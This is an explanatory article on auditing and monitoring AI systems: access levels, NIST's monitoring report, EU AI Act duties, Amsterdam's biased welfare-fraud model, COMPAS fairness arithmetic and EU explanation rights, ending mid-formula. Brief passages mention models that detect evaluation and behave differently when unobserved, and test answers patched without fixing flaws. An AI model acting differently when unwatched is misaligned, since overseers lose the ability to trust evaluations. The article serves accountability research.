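# Monitoring and auditing AI systems: their decisions, their data and their effects on society

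## What it means to monitor and audit an AI system

Monitoring and auditing are the two main ways to find out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves and whether it does what its makers and users expect and what the law requires. They are needed because most AI systems are statistical models. A developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of past examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so neither the person who receives a decision nor the organisation that issues it can simply look up the reason.

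Tests before release have limits. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may behave differently when they are not.

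An audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of claims about it, against a stated standard. Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system while it is in use. A log is a record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions, with the time and system version. A control is a rule, person or mechanism that can correct, limit or stop a system when monitoring reveals a problem.

Writers differ over what should count as an audit. *Auditing AI* (2026), an MIT Press book by a group of researchers called the Marquand House Collective, requires a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of claims, expectations or standards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also requires independence. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) would call a product team's check of its own work an evaluation and reserve "audit" for checks by units with some power and distance from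 that team. He adds that an audit only produces information, which regulators, courts or citizens' groups must then use.

### A loan application, step by step

A bank might use a model to decide on personal loans. A customer applies online for €8,000. The system takes her stated income, fetches a credit agency's file on her past payments, and estimates a 12% chance that she will fail to repay. The bank refuses everyone above 10%, so it rejects her application within seconds. The system logs the figures the model received, the estimate, the cut-off, the model's version and the time.

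Monitoring starts when bank staff look at many such records together. Each month they calculate what share of applicants the system refused, by age and sex, and how many borrowers have fallen behind on repayments. The second figure is incomplete because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists such late or missing outcomes among the main reasons auditors need to state how uncertain their measurements are.

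An audit compares the measurements with a standard, such as a requirement that two applicants with the same finances get the same answer regardless of sex. The auditor might submit pairs of invented loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the answers within a pair differ, the bank has to apply a control, such as a loan officer who can overturn the refusal or a rule that sends all applications back to human staff until the model is repaired.

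An audit's result depends on which standard the auditor picks. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates, the share of non-reoffenders whom the program had flagged as likely to reoffend, and argued that the program treated Black defendants worse. The developer replied that the program was calibrated, meaning that a given score stood for the same risk in each group. A later auditing tool confirmed both claims. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were using different definitions of fairness.

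### Three things people want to know

The refused customer will probably ask how the system reached its decision. Perhaps her short credit history pushed the estimate past the cutoff. An answer has to identify which factors changed the result in her case, not just list every factor the model uses.

She may also ask which data went into the decision. The training data and her own records are easy to confuse. The model learned from the training data, which are past loans and may come from years when the bank lent mostly to men. The system fetched her own records when it made the decision, and they may include a debt that she paid off long ago. An auditor can find the mistaken debt in a good log. The log contains nothing about the training data, so to examine those the auditor needs the developer's files or, for general-purpose models, the public summary that EU law requires.

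A system's effects on society can't be judged from its decision records alone. A lending model can apply the same rule to every applicant and still cut off credit to whole districts. An auditor can't see this in any single record, and even the bank's complete log leaves out the people who stopped applying.

### Who audits, and how far in they can see

How much an auditor can check depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's code, parameters and internal activity. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the inside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, details of how an operator uses the system, and the results of internal tests. The paper also places source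 code in this group, rather than under white-box access.

Vadlamani and colleagues match these levels to the people who usually have them:

| Who audits | Usual access | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | White-box | Examine training data and methods; attack the system to find faults |
| An outside firm | Grey-box | Review documents and test safety or fairness under agreed conditions |
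| A regulator | Grey-box or white-box | Verify legal duties; read documentation and logs |
| Researchers and civil society groups | Black-box | Probe a public system for bias or unsafe answers |
| Users | Black-box | Report failures that they meet in everyday use |

Auditors with more access to an AI system tend to be less independent of its developer. The developer's own staff have the most access, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. Outside researchers are independent but have little access.

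Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because a finite number of queries can reveal a fault but gives much weaker evidence that none exists. Nobody can try every possible input, and the auditor's own guesses decide which ones are tested. Suppose an auditor is worried that a language model, a system that produces text, panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. A white-box auditor can train a small second program to tell conservative from liberal users by the model's internal activity alone. If that program fails, the model may hold no such distinction to act on, and this is better evidence than a set of harmless transcripts. The strength of that evidence still depends on the quality of the second program, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

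Critics of black-box audits raise other problems. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box explanations, which come from changing an input and watching the output, often identify the wrong cause, and a language model's own account of its reasons tends not to match the process that produced the answer. White-box access also makes the search for faults faster, because an auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output and use this to find failures without guessing. An auditor who is allowed to train the model further on a few examples can also bring out dangerous abilities that the developer's safety training had only suppressed.

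Auditors need the training data to find out where a model's knowledge came from, because even full access to the parameters does not reveal this. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked.

Developers worry that deeper access will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work under supervision on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, and accept confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. They also propose an interface that would let auditors run white-box tests while the parameters stay on the developer's servers, though they admit that nobody has yet worked out how to make one both flexible and secure.

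Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), defend the black-box audit as the minimum because it works on any type of model, lowers the risks that come with closer access, and gives results that reflect how the system would behave in practice. A minimum may still be too little, so Diakopoulos's rule that access should match the scope of the audit is sensible. Paired applications can show that the bank's model treats men and women differently, but not whether the cause lies in old loan records. If they show no difference, that result covers only the pairs the auditor sent.

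### Monitoring a system in use

The NIST report, numbered AI 800-4 and published in March 2026, is an attempt to put the monitoring side in order. Its authors began with 23 papers, held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and followed references until they had 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. Six categories of monitoring came out of this, shown here with the bank's loan model as the example:

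| Category | What staff measure | For the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Do its estimates still match the real share of unpaid loans? |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Does the credit file arrive for every application? |
| Human factors | Whether people can understand the system and get good results from it | Do loan officers question the estimate or wave it through? |
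| Security | Whether it withstands attack and misuse | Can applicants trick it with invented figures? |
| Compliance | Whether it meets laws and standards | Does the bank keep the records that the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects are good for people | Are whole districts losing access to credit? |

A bank would notice drift through functionality monitoring. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to outcomes, that can make the system less accurate. A recession could cause drift in a loan model within months.

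The main gap Rao and colleagues report is a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, or what to do once a tool flagged something odd. Monitoring can also intrude on the people whose data pass through a system, and the participants had no settled way to weigh privacy against more detailed monitoring.

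These are the opinions of workshop participants, with a focus on generative AI, and the number of remarks on a theme is a poor guide to how common a problem is. The report also leaves out broad economic and social indicators. It includes large-scale impacts as a category, but its method focuses on the system and its immediate surroundings, so it covers AI's effects on society least thoroughly.

NIST's *New Report*, the summary on the institute's website, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing among the open questions. Vadlamani and colleagues would largely merge the two. An auditor would specify a limit, on unfair refusals for example, and then continuously estimate how likely it is that the system has broken it. That would suit the bank, because its model and customers both change. But the method works only for harms that someone has defined numerically, and they acknowledge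 that safety, unlike fairness, mostly lacks such definitions.

### The tools on offer

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 tools for AI audits and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. They defined a tool as anything auditors use, from software to checklists, and sorted the tools by the stage of an audit they serve.

There are 184 tools for setting standards and 116 for measuring performance, by the count in the paper's text (its summary table gives slightly higher figures for most stages). Far fewer tools help to discover harms (43), collect data from outside a company (42), or get controlled access to a company's own data or model (12). Only 13 support campaigns for change after an audit, and two help to communicate the results.

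The large number of standards tools is misleading, because 75 of them are statements of principle and only 8% of the group include any code or data. An auditor at the bank would find dozens of documents that support fairness but few that give a figure to test against. This fits what participants said at the NIST workshops in 2025, although Ryan Steed is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.

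Practitioners complained most often about getting data. For-profit companies built three quarters of the tools for controlled access, which lets the audited organisation decide what an auditor sees. One interviewee said that people who get access are usually "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Collecting data from outside avoids this problem, but the software breaks whenever a website changes, and the work may count as unauthorised access under US computer-misuse law. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data from volunteers. Some journalists still preferred to work from outside, because a system's outputs are what reaches people.

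The collection ends in September 2023 and covers mostly English-language tools from Western organisations. Rao and colleagues describe a market for monitoring software that has grown fast since then, so the counts are out of date, but there is still a shortage of agreed methods.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes parts of this practice mandatory for systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, which according to National Law Review include credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement. The imagined bank would therefore have to comply.

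High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help identify situations in which a system presents a risk and support monitoring after sale, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text. The Act also requires human oversight, but ordinary logs probably cannot prove that it took place. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that they typically record inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, but not how people and the system worked together. The bank's log might show that a loan officer confirmed the refusal, but not whether the officer opened the file.

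After selling an AI system, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as the system exists, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*.

The bank is not yet bound by any of these duties. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the official text on EUR-Lex now sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The amendment directly delays the logging and oversight duties. The monitoring duty is in another chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems also start on the new dates.

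The duties do not apply to a system put on the market before its compliance deadline unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs its loan model in 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to follow these rules. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline, to publish its guidance and template for providers' monitoring plans.

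## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: an audit with full access

The city of Amsterdam tested an AI model for bias and monitored it on real applicants years before EU law required such checks, and then switched it off. The model, called Smart Check, scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged some for city staff to investigate. The city also let journalists examine the model, which is rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of systems that public bodies use.

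The journalists came from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Their article, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), tells the story through the people involved, and Lighthouse Reports published the calculations separately.

### Why the city took such care

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Accounts differ on how much the algorithm contributed. Amnesty International (2023) describes it as one of the causes and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives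 it a leading role, but Lighthouse's earlier work on Rotterdam calls the extent of its role unclear.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used its own model to rank every benefit recipient by risk, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, which are short chains of questions about a person, and each new tree corrected errors left by the previous ones.

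Lighthouse Reports obtained this model and ran the same records through it twice, changing a single characteristic such as gender. It also compared the scores of real groups. Women, parents, young people and people with poor Dutch tended to score higher. The city's own evaluation showed the model was only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Rotterdam had written code to check whether the model selected some groups too often, but confirmed that it had not used the code. The city suspended the model in mid-2021, before the journalists published their findings in 2023.

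### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and passes suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and payments may stop in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

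The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening of welfare applications. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in its public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would decide, so a flag did not lead to an automatic refusal.

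The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up. Staff can therefore see how much each one raised or lowered a score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It flagged every application with a score above 0.56.

The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also tried to avoid proxies, which are inputs that look neutral but closely track such a trait. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity if people of one background live close together.

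The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The labels came from city employees, whose judgement of what was "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective, so the model could learn any prejudices they had. The training data were also unrepresentative of ordinary cases. More than half of the examples were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

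### What the participation council objected

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the plan. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. City staff had first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021.

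In response to the council's criticism, the developers reduced the number of inputs and dropped age. A notice for Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input", but omits that the consultation ended in March 2022 with the council writing that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

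A low rate of fraud makes screening hard. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 60% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It finds 18 fraudulent applications and sends about 49 honest applicants to the investigators. Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, so its flags were more likely to be right than in this example, but the council's point was about what the city may do to people who have done nothing wrong, and measuring accuracy can't settle that question.

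### The first test, and a choice between four standards

The city went ahead and ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Its experts re-examined the applications that the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against migrants and men. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the inputs did not prevent the bias, because other inputs were correlated with them.

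The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they install a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the model and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

As in the dispute over COMPAS, the American program for predicting reoffending, the verdict on bias depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common measures for the city's original model:

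| Measure | Question it answers | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the whole group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | What share of the flagged people did nothing wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does the model flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of the people who did nothing wrong does the model flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

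The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. The other three measures point to bias against non-Dutch applicants. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants do about 30% worse by false positive share and 70% worse by false positive rate.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it reasoned that a needless investigation harms people and that every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as a measure of efficiency that captures little of the effect on vulnerable groups. This choice is defensible, but it was based on values, and the elected city council had no part in it. Council members first heard of the project in March 2023, when the city was ready to start the pilot.

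### Why no model can pass every test

The city could not have avoided the choice by building a better-balanced model. Four quantities are tied together for any system that flags people:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group that has the trait sought, here a faulty application.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who have the trait. It equals one minus the false discovery rate.
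- The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of people with the trait whom the system flags.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags all the same.

The relation between them is:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

This follows from counting people. Suppose a model has a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, and that 30% of applications are faulty in group A and 10% in group B.

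| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 300 | 100 |
| Faulty applications flagged (TPR 0.6) | 180 | 60 |
| All applications flagged (PPV 0.6) | 300 | 100 |
| Sound applications flagged | 120 | 40 |
| All sound applications | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 17.1% | 4.4% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model finds the same share of faulty applications in each. But an applicant in group A who did nothing wrong is almost four times as likely to face an investigation. The city's preferred measure, the share of each group that is wrongly flagged, is also higher for group A, at 12% compared with 4% for group B.

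An engineer could lower group A's false positive rate to 4.4% and keep the PPV at 0.6 only by letting the TPR fall to about 16%. The model would then miss most of the faulty applications in group A while still finding 60% of those in group B. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no false accusations.

Amsterdam's groups did have different base rates. The figures for the original model imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were labelled "investigation-worthy". Staff assigned the labels, so part of the difference may reflect how strictly they judged each group. The formula takes the base rate as given, so it cannot show whether they judged one group more strictly.

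The formula rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the tradeoff when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

### The same conflict in COMPAS

This arithmetic lay behind the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica's 2016 analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reported a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white ones. The program had also rated 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, against 28% of Black reoffenders. The same tables show PPVs of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones, so a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. The developer, Northpointe, relied on that kind of equality in its defence.

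Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the formula above and applied it to this case. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. With base rates that far apart, no cut-off could have given the two groups both equal PPVs and equal error rates. Even with a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 for both groups, the program's false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for much of the gap that ProPublica found.

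The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and she also showed that if courts give longer sentences to people with high scores, the group with the higher false positive rate will serve more undeserved time.

The base rates are open to question. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and arrests depend on where police look as well as on what people do. ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this mistake had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive rates hardly changed, so the correction doesn't undermine ProPublica's central finding.

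### Reweighting the data

Amsterdam tried to repair its model by reweighting the training data, giving some past cases more weight than others. Among the cases labelled investigation-worthy, the developers gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the cases where nothing was wrong, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and faulty applications, so inputs correlated with nationality had less influence on the score.

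By the city's chosen measure the change worked, since Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. In the city's internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

The correction worsened other disparities that this measure did not show. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared even worse under the corrected model. The city had corrected only for nationality, and it later confirmed that its bias analysis never looked at whether applicants had children.

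Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain districts. The more finely an auditor divides the applicants, the fewer people remain in each group and the harder such a bias is to detect.

### The live pilot

The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and applicants it flagged now faced investigation. The trial took place between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports, and between April and July according to the Algorithm Register.

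The model failed on both of the city's criteria, fairness and effectiveness. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, the opposite of the original bias. It also increased the number of investigations, though the city had built it to reduce them. The share of investigations that found a problem was about the same as under the caseworkers.

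That last comparison is weaker than it sounds. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the biases of the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the caseworkers' results must come from an earlier period with different applicants.

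The model probably prompted too many investigations because half the cases in its training data were faulty. A model trained on such data tends to give scores that are too high when far fewer cases are faulty, so too many people exceeded the 0.56 threshold. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have solved this, but it found no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias. Chance may have contributed to the reversal, since the 1,600 applications left few wrongly flagged people in each group to compare.

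Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months to refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 and later said he could not have justified continuing with an algorithm that showed so much bias. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

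### How much the outsiders could check

The journalists had the code, several versions of the model and extensive documents, which is far more than most outside auditors get. They did not have individual applicants' records, because European data protection law barred the city from sharing them. They wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data, and the staff sent back totals for eight demographic characteristics, before and after reweighting.

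This arrangement let them calculate the model's error rates for each group, and so apply the measures that the city itself had used. In Rotterdam they had the model and its training data, but no figures on how accurate it was for each group. They could show that women scored higher than men, but not whether women had broken the rules more often.

The audit's weakness is that the city produced the numbers itself. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, and the totals largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and the results for the reweighted model differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding errors, though the main findings stayed the same. An auditor checking a less cooperative organisation would need to verify such totals independently.

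### Two readings of the case

De Koning and others on the project regard the trial as a responsible experiment. The city set its criteria in advance, limited the trial and stopped when the model fell short, so on this view the audit worked as intended. Rotterdam, by comparison, used its model for about four years.

The reweighted model had passed its tests before the pilot, but live monitoring showed that it was flawed. The city had stated in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. If Amsterdam had relied on those tests, it would have put a flawed model into general use. However, finding the flaws through a live pilot harmed the people it wrongly flagged.

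De Zwart, by contrast, argues that the city used every recommended tool on a fundamentally bad idea, because it is not legitimate to judge people's future conduct from data about past behaviour. Amnesty International considers it almost impossible to develop such systems without bias. The pilot cannot prove so general a claim, because several of Smart Check's known faults, such as the unrepresentative training data and the low threshold, were specific to this model, and another team might avoid them. Elected politicians have to address the objection to profiling people who are mostly honest, because it would apply even to an accurate model and a bias test cannot resolve it.

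Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) is a letter that the city executive sent to the local court of audit weeks before the pilot ended. In it, the executive rejected a ban on algorithms but agreed that high-risk ones should need its approval. It also promised to discuss with the city council how far bias can be excluded and what trade-offs that would involve.

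According to both the same letter and the court of audit, bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, screening returned to caseworkers, whose errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said her group had always considered the old process discriminatory too. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

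## A refused phone contract: explaining one decision to the person affected

The bias tests on Smart Check compared groups of applicants, so they could not show why the model had flagged any one applicant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people demand that kind of explanation. A dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month has settled much of what the explanation must contain.

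An Austrian mobile operator refused a phone contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company had already told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

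In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The decision became final, but the company told CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, refused to act because it thought she had received enough information. She sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert concluded that it had to give CK at least her own data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

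The Vienna court had reason to want such a check, because the operator had turned CK away as unable to pay €10 a month even though the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The court referred its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

### What the Court required

The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision about them. The company must explain concisely and in plain language "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. A complicated system does not excuse the company from this duty.

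The judges ruled that sending the customer a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The GDPR lets a person state her view of an automated decision and contest it, which she cannot do without understanding the reasons. The judges suggested that a national court could accept information about how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

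The words "actually applied" mean that if the company gave CK one profile and the operator another, it must now give her access to the real one and explain why the two differ. But the judges did not require the expert's list of other scores, so although she can demand a true explanation, she is not guaranteed the means to check it herself.

A company that wants to withhold information to protect a trade secret or other people's data must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The judges found that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a business secret.

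The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the dispute itself to the national court (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). By the time it ruled, more than five years had passed since CK's first victory. Within two weeks of the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers that a general description of a scoring method would probably not suffice. A company's answer has to deal with the individual case, and the authority can fine companies that fail to give such an answer.

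### When a score counts as a decision

CK's right depended on an earlier case about who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A German woman had failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

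If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed her an explanation. The agency could have replied that it had made no decision, and the bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

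The ruling was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It makes such scoring by credit agencies unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Scoring may fall outside this rule if the lender treats the score as one factor among many and so does not draw strongly on it. An outsider can hardly tell how strongly a lender draws on the score without seeing how often low scorers get loans.

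Regulators have since extended the broad reading of "decision" beyond credit. In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, considers how social media platforms choose what to show users. It does not rule out that showing a user particular content could count as a decision under Article 22, especially where the consequences for that person can be serious.

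### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which covers some decisions that a human makes with a system's help. *Article 86*, the official text on the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

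Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore considers it relevant only where the GDPR right does not apply. The most likely example is a loan officer's refusal of a loan after considering a model's estimate along with other evidence. The GDPR right might not cover that refusal, because the decision was not solely automated.

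It is doubtful whether anyone can use the new right yet. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives a general starting date of 2 August 2026, which includes Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it probably cannot apply until the delayed rules defining those systems do.

The consumer organisation BEUC wants the EU to read Article 86 in light of CK's case. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that an explanation must let people recognise a breach of the law, such as missing human oversight, and that companies should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. These demands go well beyond the wording of Article 86, and BEUC is a lobby group. BEUC also calls for official guidance, which is harder to dispute. The European Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on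 how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, and IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that they could adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### A small credit score

None of these laws prescribes a method for producing an explanation. Two common methods give different answers, and an invented score for phone contracts is enough to see how. Every applicant starts with 80 points, and the company accepts anyone who ends up with at least 50. It deducts points for three things:

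| Item in the applicant's file | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Income below €2,000 a month | 15 |
| A missed payment in the past three years | 30 |
| Less than a year at the current address | 20 |

The company regards the last two as signs of the same problem, so if both apply it deducts only the larger amount, 30 points.

An applicant earns €1,900 a month, has missed one payment and moved eight months ago. She loses 15 points for her income and a combined 30 for the missed payment and the move. Her score is 35, and the company refuses her a contract.

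### Splitting the score among its inputs

The first method divides the 45 lost points among the three inputs. Income accounts for 15, but the missed payment and the recent move share a single deduction of 30, and the rule does not define how to split it between them.

Shapley values provide a way to divide it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. The calculation starts from a reference applicant, here someone with no deductions. It replaces that person's data with the real applicant's, one input at a time, and notes how many points each replacement costs. Because the cost can depend on the order, the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average:

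| Order of replacement | Income | Missed payment | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, payment, move | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Income, move, payment | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Payment, income, move | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Payment, move, income | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Move, income, payment | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Move, payment, income | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **15** | **20** | **10** |

When the missed payment comes before the move, it costs the full 30 points and the move adds nothing. When the move comes first, it costs 20 and the missed payment adds only the remaining 10. For a score with n inputs, the general formula is:

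φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

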